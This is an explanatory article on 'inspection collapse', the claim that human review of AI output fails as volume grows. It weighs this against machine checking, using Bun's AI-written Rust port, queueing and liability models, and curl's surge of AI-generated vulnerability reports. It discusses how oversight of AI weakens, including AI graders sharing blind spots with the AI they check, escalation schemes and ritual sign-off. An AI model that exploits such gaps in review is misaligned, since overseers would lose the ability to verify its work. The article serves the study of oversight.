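# Inspection collapse: whether people or machines can check AI outputs at volume

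## What the argument says, and the answer to it

Inspection collapse is the predicted failure of human review when AI systems produce work faster than people can read it. People would keep approving the work but no longer know what they were approving. The usual reply is that machines can also check the work, so cheaply that volume stops mattering. The dispute covers code, research papers, patent applications and business decisions.

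Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language (Zig) to another (Rust). Bun's creator had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate the whole program in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute. After eleven days, one engineer faced a proposed change that added 1,009,272 lines. Reading it at 500 lines an hour, an assumed and fairly brisk pace, would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

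Sumner spent less than a year on it. Bun already had a test suite with over a million assertions, small checks on what the program should do, and the new code had to pass all of them. Two further copies of Claude examined every piece of code with instructions to find faults. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, then merged the change. The change caused 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now broke, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the version shipped to users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is an interested party's account. One can read it as a success for machine checking, or as a million lines going into a popular program without any person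 having read them all.

### Terms

Inspection means examining a finished output to decide whether it is good enough to use. A defect is an output that fails the standard a fully informed reviewer would apply, and the defect rate is the share of outputs that are defects. Coverage is the share of outputs that a person or machine inspects at the required depth. Among the outputs inspected, the detection rate is the share of defects the inspector catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs the inspector flags as defects.

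Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports, 500 of them defective, and its one reviewer has time to read 400 picked at random. About 20 of those 400 will be defective. If the reviewer detects 80% of the defective reports he or she reads, and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, the reviewer will catch 16 defective reports and flag 38 of the 380 good ones. That leaves 484 defective reports undetected, 480 of which nobody read.

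The detection rate is hard to know outside an invented example. The 19 regressions in Bun got past every check, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of defects, including any not yet found.

The reviewer in the office might be doing either of two jobs, screening or estimation. Screening, which is what the collapse argument is about, means inspecting outputs one by one to stop the defective ones. Estimation means inspecting some outputs to learn the defect rate of all of them. If the office receives 100,000 reports next year and the reviewer still reads 400, screening reaches 0.4% of them and stops almost none of the defective ones, but those 400 still give about as good an estimate of the defect rate as before. Manufacturers argued over these two uses of inspection long before AI, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming urged them to stop relying on mass inspection.

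### The collapse argument

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make the argument for software companies. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes it for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In common terms it runs:

1. AI output grows faster than the time people have to review it.
2. Each output takes a roughly fixed amount of human time to review properly.
3. When the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, they skip or skim outputs and catch a smaller share of the defects.
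4. Nothing else checks as well as a person.

Hence, past some volume, human review survives in name only.

Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs in a period and L is the reviewer time each one needs, so V × L is the review load. C is review capacity, the reviewer time available at the required depth. Once load exceeds capacity, the share of outputs reviewed at that depth can be at most C/(V × L). If load compounds each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, load must eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. Naito applies the argument only to places where anyone may submit. A hospital whose own doctors use AI for diagnosis controls its caseload and may well keep up.

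Premise 2 is less obvious, since tools can make reviewers faster and better AI might leave them less to correct. Naito divides the time per output into identifying what kind of statement a passage is (fact, inference or opinion), judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the judgment, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that more accurate AI shortens only the judging, largely because reviewers who seldom find errors check less, but offers no measurements and calls the whole constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument doesn't need the time per output to be fixed, though. If volume doubles every year, load still grows unless tools at least halve the time per output every year.

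*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of the demand for evaluators, illustrates premise 3 with a worked example. Programs can check 20% of outputs, and people have time to check half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When volume doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share drops to 0.4.

Real reviewers do not always skip a check entirely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studies developers who use software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps. These developers came to rely mainly on skimming to review an agent's work, and they used passing tests as a proxy for correct code. The study treats these habits as necessary adaptations to the workload rather than laziness.

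Review does not collapse in the worked example. A reviewer who reads as carefully as before, but reaches a smaller share of the output, catches about as many defects a week as ever while more slip past. Romanchuk and Bondar make a stronger claim. They posit a threshold beyond which reviewers have too little time per decision to understand it, and review becomes what they call ritual review: "The signature persists; the understanding does not." They derive the threshold from their definitions and do not measure where it lies. Reaching it also seems to depend on reviewers dividing their time among all the decisions. A team that reads one change in ten properly and approves the rest unread never reaches it. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude such a team by assuming that every decision needs its own human signature and that the organisation prefers speed to depth.

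The preference for speed is a fifth premise. Review becomes nominal only if an institution releases work anyway when its reviewers fall behind. It could instead let the queue grow and still properly review whatever it releases. Naito recommends something close to this, which is to cap the load that enters review, measured by countable features of each submission, and send whatever exceeds the cap through a slower route.

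Premise 4 matters most for what follows. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that automated tests show only that the code passed the tests somebody thought to write. They add that more tests can make matters worse, because a busy reviewer sees that the tests passed and stops reading the code. Naito objects that a checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two tend to miss the same errors.

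Some of this is about accuracy and some about responsibility, and settling one may not settle the other. If a machine caught more defects than any person, premise 4 would be false as a claim about accuracy. Naito could still reply that accountability rests with a person, and that a person who signs off by relying on an unverified machine has certified something nobody reviewed. No level of accuracy would answer that objection, but changing who is responsible for what might. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves suggest making people responsible for whole batches or systems instead of single decisions.

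### The counterargument

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, agrees with nearly all of premises 1 to 3 and concludes that people should stop reviewing most code. In a shorter essay Monperrus puts this as a rule: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." The checker should be an automated grader, meaning any program that scores or passes outputs without a person. It may be a test suite or an LLM judge, a large language model that gives verdicts on outputs. Spelled out, the counterargument is:

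(A) A machine check costs little and keeps getting cheaper.

(B) Its verdicts are accurate enough.

(C) The human effort that keeps it accurate does not grow with volume.

Hence the bottleneck goes.

In the example from *Execution and Evaluation*, programs can check every output, so the checked share stays at 1 however fast volume grows. This extreme case is easy to accept, and the dispute is over how much work resembles it.

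Monperrus notes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing, and that a change often waits more than a day for comments, whereas an agent can review every change as it arrives. The evidence that agents review accurately is weaker. Monperrus runs no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, of which the best agents solve more than 80%. Solving a problem is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's solution, so the score doesn't show how often agents catch faults or raise false alarms. A better point is that premise 4 compares machines with actual human reviewers, and Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which found that human code review seldom catches deep errors of logic. Monperrus also concedes that a model may miss the same mistakes when reviewing code that it tends to make when writing it.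 The paper's general remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree before a change is accepted.

(C) gets the least attention and may be the hardest to satisfy. Monperrus would have people review only changes that an agent flags as uncertain or that carry high risk, an arrangement known as escalation. If agents escalate 2% of changes, people review 200 a month when the volume is 10,000. When the volume reaches 500,000, they review 10,000, as many as the entire earlier volume. For human effort to stay flat, the escalated share has to fall as fast as volume rises, and the graders have to stay accurate without a growing supply of human verdicts to correct them.

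*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical framework for human effort in AI-assisted work, suggests where that might happen. It sorts tasks by how new they are and by how far a program can check the result. Human effort stays roughly constant only for routine work that a program can check, such as ordinary bug fixes. It grows in proportion to the amount of work for standard reports, which are routine but need a reader. Novel work that a program can check also takes more effort as it increases, because somebody still has to specify what is wanted, but the growth is slower. If this is right, (C) is true of only one kind of work.

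At least one team has already worked largely as the counterargument recommends. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI group that spent five months building a product with no hand-written code. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 changes and ended with about a million lines. Human time for testing became the bottleneck, so the team passed almost all review to agents and made human review optional. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI code. That did not scale, so they wrote down their standards as mechanical rules for agents to apply. This is a small-scale example of (C), since judgment exercised once is reused on every later change. The product was an internal beta in which mistakes were easy to correct. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and says the team does not know how such a codebase will hold up over years.

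*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a version of this reply for scientific publishing. It argues that if reviewers refuse AI help while the number of claims keeps rising, they guarantee the collapse they fear. It proposes using AI for concrete audits, such as rerunning a paper's code and repeating its experiments with different random seeds, rather than for imitating reviewers' opinions.

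### Too many, or too hard

A person may fail to check an AI output because there are too many to check, or because no person could judge it even with unlimited time. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguished the two in a post on scalable oversight, the search for ways to assess the actions of AI systems that may be very capable. Shlegeris thinks a more central case for scalable oversight is an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, though they could understand any one of them with enough investigation. The usual example is a brilliant AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. When the number of actions is the problem, oversight is limited by the human time available for each one, and better oversight means reaching a better verdict in the same time.

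Bun was a problem of volume. A competent engineer could have compared any one file with its original, but there were 1,448 files. The two problems merge at the extreme, since an action that would take a project's entire budget to understand cannot be understood in practice.

The distinction between volume and difficulty determines what people can find out about (B). When the problem is volume, people can still judge a few hundred outputs carefully and compare a grader's verdicts with their own. They can't do this when the outputs are too difficult for them to judge, so a grader's accuracy becomes much harder to establish. Both arguments above concern volume.

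### Other names, and an ancestor

"Inspection collapse" does not appear to be an established term. The idea goes by several other names, with slightly different meanings. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses "verification bottleneck" for the structural limit reached when checking AI-generated content holds back an organisation's output, and "verification burden" for the resulting labour. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) is about checks that researchers leave undone and pass on to peer reviewers when they submit. "Oversight saturation" comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department. The study's risk factors include agents that act faster and at greater scale than people can scrutinise. "Collapse" implies that reviewers have stopped doing their job, whereas a bottleneck or a debt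 could mean only that they are doing it late.

The worry is older than generative AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed operators in process plants and on flight decks. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits Bainbridge's article with considerable influence on research into people and machines.

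Although those operators had too little to look at and today's reviewers have too much, Bainbridge anticipated much of the present dispute. Managers who made operators keep a log to hold their attention found that people can write down numbers without noticing them, a form of ritual review. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare faults, then asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working properly.

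## How quickly output outgrows reviewing time

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 100,000 outputs a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. That makes 5,000 hours of reviewing a day, or full-time work for 625 people. A large company could hire that many, but if output grows by 30% a year and the review time per output stays the same, it will need about 2,300 reviewers after five years and 8,600 after ten. Growth of 30% is plausible. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, rose by 26.8% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026.

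### When load overtakes capacity

Naito also calculates when reviewing load overtakes capacity. Growth in volume compounds with growth in the time each output takes to review. If volume grows by 20% a year and review time per output by 10%, load grows by 32% a year (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32).

Call the yearly growth rate of load g. Load that starts at W₀ reaches W₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years. Naito assumes that capacity grows in a straight line, as it does when an office adds the same number of reviewers every year. Capacity that starts at C₀ then reaches C₀(1 + at), where a is the yearly addition as a fraction of the original staff. Load catches up when the two expressions are equal. Dividing both by W₀, and writing s for the ratio of capacity to load at the start, gives:

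(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

The left side grows by a fixed percentage each year and the right side by a fixed amount, so the left side eventually becomes larger. With no hiring, a is zero and the two sides are equal at t = ln s / ln(1 + g).

Suppose the company starts with 1,250 reviewers, twice as many as it needs. At 30% annual growth, the load reaches capacity after ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years. Starting with 2,500 reviewers would add another 2.6 years, and so would each further doubling. Permanently cutting the load by 95% has the same effect as multiplying the staff by 20, and adds ln 20 / ln 1.3 = 11.4 years.

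| Change, for a company that starts with twice the capacity it needs | What it alters | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.6 |
| Hire 125 more reviewers every year | Level | 3.9 |
| Double the staff once, or halve reading time once | Level | 5.3 |
| Cut the load by 95% for good | Level | 14.1 |
| Slow the growth of load from 30% to 15% a year | Growth rate | 5.0 |
| Enlarge the staff by 20% every year | Growth rate | 8.7 |
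| Enlarge the staff by 30% every year | Growth rate | Never |
| Shorten reading time by a quarter every year | Growth rate | Never |

Naito treats the difference between level and growth rate as decisive. A change of level delays the crossing by some years, while a change of growth rate lengthens all the remaining time proportionally or prevents the crossing. The difference matters less over a short horizon. In the table, doubling the staff once delays the crossing slightly longer than halving the growth rate does, and a permanent 95% cut delays it beyond most institutions' planning horizons. Changes of level help much less when growth is faster. If load doubled every year, doubling the staff would delay the crossing by one year and the 95% cut would delay it by just over four.

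### What the dates rest on

Naito's argument applies only to an institution that lets anyone submit and meets three other conditions: errors there can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical or formal check can establish that an output is correct, and a human reviewer or the organisation that uses the AI answers for the errors that come to light. The argument doesn't apply to the company with 100,000 outputs a day, because it could run fewer agents.

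Naito has no measurements to calibrate the model, so the paper reports 100,000 runs with values drawn from assumed ranges. Each year, the volume of submissions grows by 10 to 27%, the time each one needs grows by 10 to 40%, and the institution adds 10 to 20% of its original capacity. The institution starts out using 10 to 50% of its capacity. In the median run, load exceeds capacity in year five.

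Much of that speed comes from the growth in time per submission, for which Naito has no direct evidence. With every value at the middle of its range, the crossing comes after a little more than four years. If time per submission stays constant and the other values are unchanged, the crossing comes after nearly fourteen years. The early date therefore depends on a stronger claim than premise 2, which says only that the time per output stays roughly fixed.

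The growth in volume is uncertain too. Naito bases the range partly on a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 24% and 89%. As Naito points out, these are one-time jumps, and converting them to yearly rates means guessing how fast the remaining authors will adopt the tools. If every author raised their output by 89% and then stopped, volume would not quite double, and an office with twice the capacity it needed would never fall behind. The theorem assumes lasting compound growth, which seems quite possible but would require AI to keep making submissions easier to produce, or to keep bringing in new submitters, year after year.

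### Queues before the crossing

Review delays can become long well before load reaches capacity, because work arrives unevenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) treats a review team as a queue. Other things equal, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is load divided by capacity. For a team at 70% of capacity, this factor is 2.3. If load grows 30% in a year, the team reaches 91% of capacity and the factor rises to 10.1. Work then waits more than four times as long, even though the team can still, on average, do all of it. At 100%, the wait grows without limit.

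The model also gives a reason for premise 3 that doesn't depend on reviewers being tired or careless. An hour spent on one output delays every output behind it. As the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to minimise the combined harm from errors and delay will therefore check fewer outputs and spend less time on the risky ones.

Bartolucci and Vivo's time per output, unlike Naito's, includes the time spent repairing defects that reviewers miss. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person reviews a draft in 15 minutes, but one draft in ten later turns out to be defective and takes five hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 45 minutes. Yet if tasks arrive at random, at a rate that would keep someone working by hand busy 80% of the time, Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives an average wait of two hours without AI and two hours and 49 minutes with it, because each five-hour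 repair delays every task behind it. If one draft in five needed repair, the average time per task would be 75 minutes, and using AI would increase the workload.

### How much goes unchecked

The worked example in *Execution and Evaluation*, where coverage falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when volume doubles, comes from a general formula. In Naito's symbols, with m for the share of outputs that programs can check, it is:

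coverage = m + (1 − m) × C/(V × L)

Coverage, the share of outputs that get checked, cannot exceed 1. In the example, m is 0.2, so programs check 200 of 1,000 outputs. People have time to check half of the other 800, which leaves 400 unchecked. If volume rises to 2,000, programs check 400, but people still have time for only 400, so 1,200 go unchecked. Doubling the volume therefore triples the number of unchecked outputs. As volume keeps growing, coverage falls towards 0.2 but never below it, because programs still check 20% of the outputs.

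Raising m helps less than expected unless m comes close to 1. If programs could check 80% of outputs and people had time for half of the rest, coverage would fall only from 0.9 to 0.85 when volume doubled. But the number of unchecked outputs would triple, from 100 to 300, because people could check no more than before. The formula holds capacity fixed, so it describes the short run, and it does not show how many unchecked outputs are defective.

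### Why a firm would release unchecked work

Catalini and colleagues offer an economic reason why firms would release work they have not checked. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is:

expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

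Feedback delay is the time until events show whether the output was right. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, whereas an investor in a start-up may wait years. The delay is a burden because the expert who approved the output remains responsible for it throughout. Feedback delay therefore differs from Naito's reading time, since an expert might read an investment proposal in an hour and have to answer for it for a decade.

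Experience lowers the cost of verifying work, since an expert can often foresee how it will turn out. But experts also charge more. If someone with four times the experience earns eight times the wage, having that person verify the work costs twice as much.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage, and it can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than its verification budget. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". People keep doing the tasks that are expensive to automate, whether or not anyone can verify them. As computing power grows, almost every task becomes cheap to automate, but the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to verify, and any automation beyond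 that limit falls in the Runaway Risk Zone.

Firms have an incentive to use AI on those tasks when others bear most of the harm from mistakes. Suppose one output in a hundred is defective, each defect does $10,000 of harm, and a check that catches every defect costs $40 per output. Each check prevents $100 of expected harm, which is more than it costs. But a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm would spend $40 to save $10, so it will release the work unchecked. If the law made it bear half, it would save $50 and would check. In the model, firms that bear almost none of the harm cut verification to the minimum. Competition makes this worse, because unverified work is cheaper and buyers struggle to tell it from verified work.

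Romanchuk and Bondar assumed that organisations prefer speed to depth. The model by Catalini and colleagues suggests where that preference might come from and implies that liability law could change it. The rest of the model is harder to test. Catalini and colleagues stipulate the shapes of the curves, so they can show the direction of change but not its speed. Their pessimistic result also requires that people do the verifying. The model allows for AI verifiers, whose cost would fall along with the cost of automation, and they reject that solution only because they expect such verifiers to give false confidence.

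### Hiring more reviewers

Naito argues that more hiring increases reviewing capacity linearly at best. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, is a counterexample. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that the conference's reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, or about 43% a year. The number of reviews rose even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, so each paper now gets about four reviews instead of three.

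Reviewing capacity, then, compounded for seven years, partly because the conference has required since 2025 that every submission have an author who is registered to review. A rule like that changes how fast capacity grows, because each new paper brings a new reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' confidence in their own judgment fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale between 2019 and 2026, mostly before 2024. Neither decline amounts to a collapse, although counting reviews and words is a weak test of whether reviewers still find the errors.

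Requiring submitters to review works only while the number of submitters keeps pace with the number of papers. Nee and colleagues found 170% more authors with at least ten mathematics submissions in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, and someone who submits ten papers has no more time to review than someone who submits one. Some institutions, such as patent offices, could hardly ask applicants to examine one another's applications.

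Experts who can check the work may also become harder to hire. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to verify work by first doing it themselves, so automating junior jobs cuts off the supply of future experts. *Execution and Evaluation* describes a similar mechanism and adds that the shortage would appear only once the juniors missing today would have become senior. It is too early to observe that shortage. The paper tested for a fall in entry-level employment and found none, but its data did not cover hiring.

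### More accurate models

Reviewers can have more mistakes to catch even as better models make them less often, because the volume of output also grows. Naito gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. The agency then makes 50% more harmful approvals than before. If volume grows by 30% a year, the defect rate has to fall by about 23% a year to keep the number of defects constant.

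That is a demanding pace, but the model doesn't rule it out, and a steady fall of that kind would change the growth rate. It also matters whether one counts defects or measures the defect rate. Naito counts them, arguing that every serious failure matters in high-loss fields. A publisher of product descriptions might reasonably care only about the rate, and would see three times the volume at half the rate as an improvement.

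More accurate AI reduces reviewers' work only if the institution lets them read less. If it still requires a full check of every output, 100,000 outputs take about 5,000 hours whether a tenth or a thousandth of them are defective. Paying people to do those checks properly may even cost more as accuracy improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which finds that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

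Suppose an employer cannot see how carefully reviewers read, so it pays them a bonus whenever an output turns out to be right. Careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. If one output in 20 is defective, careful reading raises the chance of the bonus by at most 5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $100 to be worth the effort. If one in 200 is defective, the bonus must be at least $1,000, and the employer pays it on nearly every output because nearly all of them were right before review. An employer who could observe the effort would avoid this problem.

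### Less time per output

Premise 2 is weakest where tools can shorten the check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* supports the premise with a simulation in which a task consists of many small decisions, some of them new to the AI agent. Replacing an average agent with one that makes fewer errors and corrects most of its own cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but total effort still rose in proportion to task size. By Naito's arithmetic, that improvement is a one-time gain that 30% annual growth would offset in about three years.

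The paper acknowledges, however, that this proportionality follows from its assumption that each new decision takes a person a fixed amount of effort. An agent that learned during a task could need less and less guidance, and human effort might then grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. A series of one-off improvements can also lower the growth rate of reviewing time in practice, if each arrives before rising volume cancels out the last. To offset 30% annual growth in volume, these improvements would have to shorten the average check by about 23% a year.

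There is little evidence on whether review time is rising or falling, and most of it comes from software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The number of rounds doesn't directly measure time, but this finding gives little reason to think that AI-written code is quicker to review.

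Review effort also varies widely around the average. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers instantly accepted 28.3% of 33,707 code changes written by agents, while a minority took a great deal of back-and-forth. Some of the instant acceptances may be changes nobody read. The researchers trained a program to predict which changes would take the most effort, using simple features such as the size of a change and the types of file it touches. The fifth of changes it ranked highest contained 69% of the high-effort ones. A team that turned those away would lower its average review time considerably, but this would be a one-time reduction.

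### Controlling the volume

Many workplaces, like Naito's hospital, control their own volume. A software team, for example, could slow growth most directly by telling its agents to write less. Naito concludes that workplaces don't need to limit submissions where volume grows by 5% a year or less.

Some evidence suggests that developers do adjust. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined agent-written changes to public software projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% that is usual for human-written changes. If growing volume made reviewers give up, we would expect the share to rise. The researchers are wary of such trends, though, because some of their findings reverse under other reasonable choices of method. Another study also found that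 individual reviewers relaxed their scrutiny over time. And a firm that can limit volume may not do so, especially if it bears little of the cost of its mistakes.

Institutions that must accept submissions from anyone can limit how many each person makes. In Naito's runs, a limit keeps demand for review within capacity for at least 30 years if the reviewing time per submission stays constant. If that time grows, perhaps because applicants put more into each application, a limit alone does little. Naito would then also make unusually long or complex submissions harder to file, which delays the median year in which demand overtakes capacity from year five to year eight. Most of that delay disappears if applicants learn to evade the rule within about six years. Even when the rule works, half of the demand in year ten exceeds capacity in the median run, compared with 82% with extra hiring alone.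 The institution would have to queue the excess, hold a lottery for places or turn it away.

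## Where submissions have already overwhelmed reviewers

Naito's model uses assumed numbers, but some institutions have published real ones. The fullest record comes from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project almost every week.

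### Bug reports and errata

Anyone can report a suspected security vulnerability in the program curl. In September 2025, three or four reports arrived each week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A team of seven maintainers assessed them. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

At that time curl paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities, and people were submitting a great many false ones generated with language models. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, lists what Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026.

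The false reports mostly stopped, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes reports arriving from March at about double the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16% were real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, and more of the rest than before identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all showed signs of AI. False reports may have declined because ending the bounty drove off the people sending junk, or because the models improved. Both changes happened within a few weeks, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

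Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May more than one report arrived a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each real vulnerability, somebody had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find when the flaw entered the code, draft a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. Stenberg spent almost all day on this and worked more than his usual 50 hours a week.

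Better reports did not reduce the team's work. If the confirmed share is the same as in 2024 and there are four to five times as many reports, there are also four to five times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Naito predicts this, because a more accurate model leaves reviewers with more accepted submissions, and each needs a response. Stenberg rejects calls to ignore the reports. He writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they are typically correct, and that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it leaves users exposed.

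The team instead accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, a month Stenberg called the "curl summer of bliss". In his weekly email of August 7, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a real vulnerability. Maintainers had expected a flood, but this was about the same rate as in May, so people had not simply saved up July's reports and sent them in August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reported no emergencies or unhappy customers from the month, though it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything.

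The relief ended in October, when about ten reports a day came in over a weekend and the days after it, some twenty times the rate of a year earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. From October 26, curl had people file all but the most serious reports in public, where anyone could help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years would have been public under this rule. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that the work per report stays the same and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but he hopes to spread the work among more people.

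Then curl asked for more reports. It joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important open-source software, and on November 5 received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. The defect rate was 9% if a defect is a report that identifies no problem at all, but 89% if it is a report that wrongly claims a vulnerability. Stenberg calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to label things vulnerabilities, and adds that curl had recently made its own criteria for a vulnerability stricter.

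The curl team kept assessing the submissions it accepted, so this was not ritual review. Under the strain, the team worked longer hours, neglected features and closed to submissions for a month. Contrary to the fifth premise, it put depth before speed. A court couldn't close for a month as a volunteer project can.

The link to AI is strong here, although Stenberg infers it from the wording of reports and from detailed duplicates and has not measured it. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in a poll that they saw the same trend. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects without the problem had less reason to answer.

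The collapse argument needs the growth to compound, and it is less clear that it will. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented under Stenberg's April post that AI tools were clearing out old bugs, some more than ten years old. The developer expected fewer reports once those bugs were gone. Stenberg says a plateau is possible within a few years but notes that developers keep adding flaws along with new features. October's rate of ten reports a day suggests that curl, at least, had not yet reached a plateau.

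In May 2026 GitHub, which hosts curl's code and much of the world's other software, said its own bug bounty had seen a sharp rise in reports that showed no real security impact, as well as growth in legitimate ones. It began to require a working demonstration of every attack and to reward minor findings with merchandise instead of money. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub cut public rewards by at least half in July, to a fixed $10,000 for a critical finding, while researchers in an invitation-only tier can earn $30,000 or more.

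AI may be only part of the cause in this case. GitHub named it among the new tools that make it easier to get into security research, and said it welcomed AI-assisted reports that a person had validated. It did not publish the number of reports or the share that involved AI. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, blames AI more directly than the company did.

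Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he announces that he will not look at reports sent after November 25, 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the relevant book. He blames language models for the number of reports his readers now send. He insists on verifying each report himself, so he can't check more of them by hiring help.

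Knuth gives no counts, but he took a random sample, which indicated that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that others had already sent in. He doesn't call the reports false. He could identify the problem from the sample alone, along with a remedy that takes less work than reading every report. Once the list of known errors is up to date, readers can check it before they write.

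### Papers and their reviews

Naito collects most of the figures usually quoted about scholarship from separate studies and announcements. The 24% to 89% rise in output among preprint authors who adopted language models is probably the best evidence that AI itself raises volume, because a count of all submissions would also include the effects of a growing field. Even so, the rise may partly reflect people adopting a writing tool just when they have more to write.

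arXiv has acted twice. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, and attributed the surge behind this largely to writing with language models. In 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. The second rule is looser than it sounds. It allows sixteen papers in eight months, well above the ten that Nee and colleagues used to pick out busy mathematicians. It stops only the most prolific authors, and does nothing about a growing number of people who each submit a little more.

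At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the number of reviews kept up with the number of papers, as the previous section described. But Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-written. Human reviewers may therefore not have kept up, and AI may have written the reviews they could not.

Removing the estimated 21% of reviews that AI wrote outright from the 2026 total in *Execution and Evaluation* leaves roughly 3.1 reviews per paper, compared with 3.0 in 2019. People therefore wrote about as many reviews per paper as they had seven years earlier, for more than twelve times as many papers. The AI-written reviews account for nearly all of the rise from three reviews per paper to four. This calculation assumes that the 21% estimate is right, which depends on how well anyone can detect AI text, and it doesn't account for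 reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

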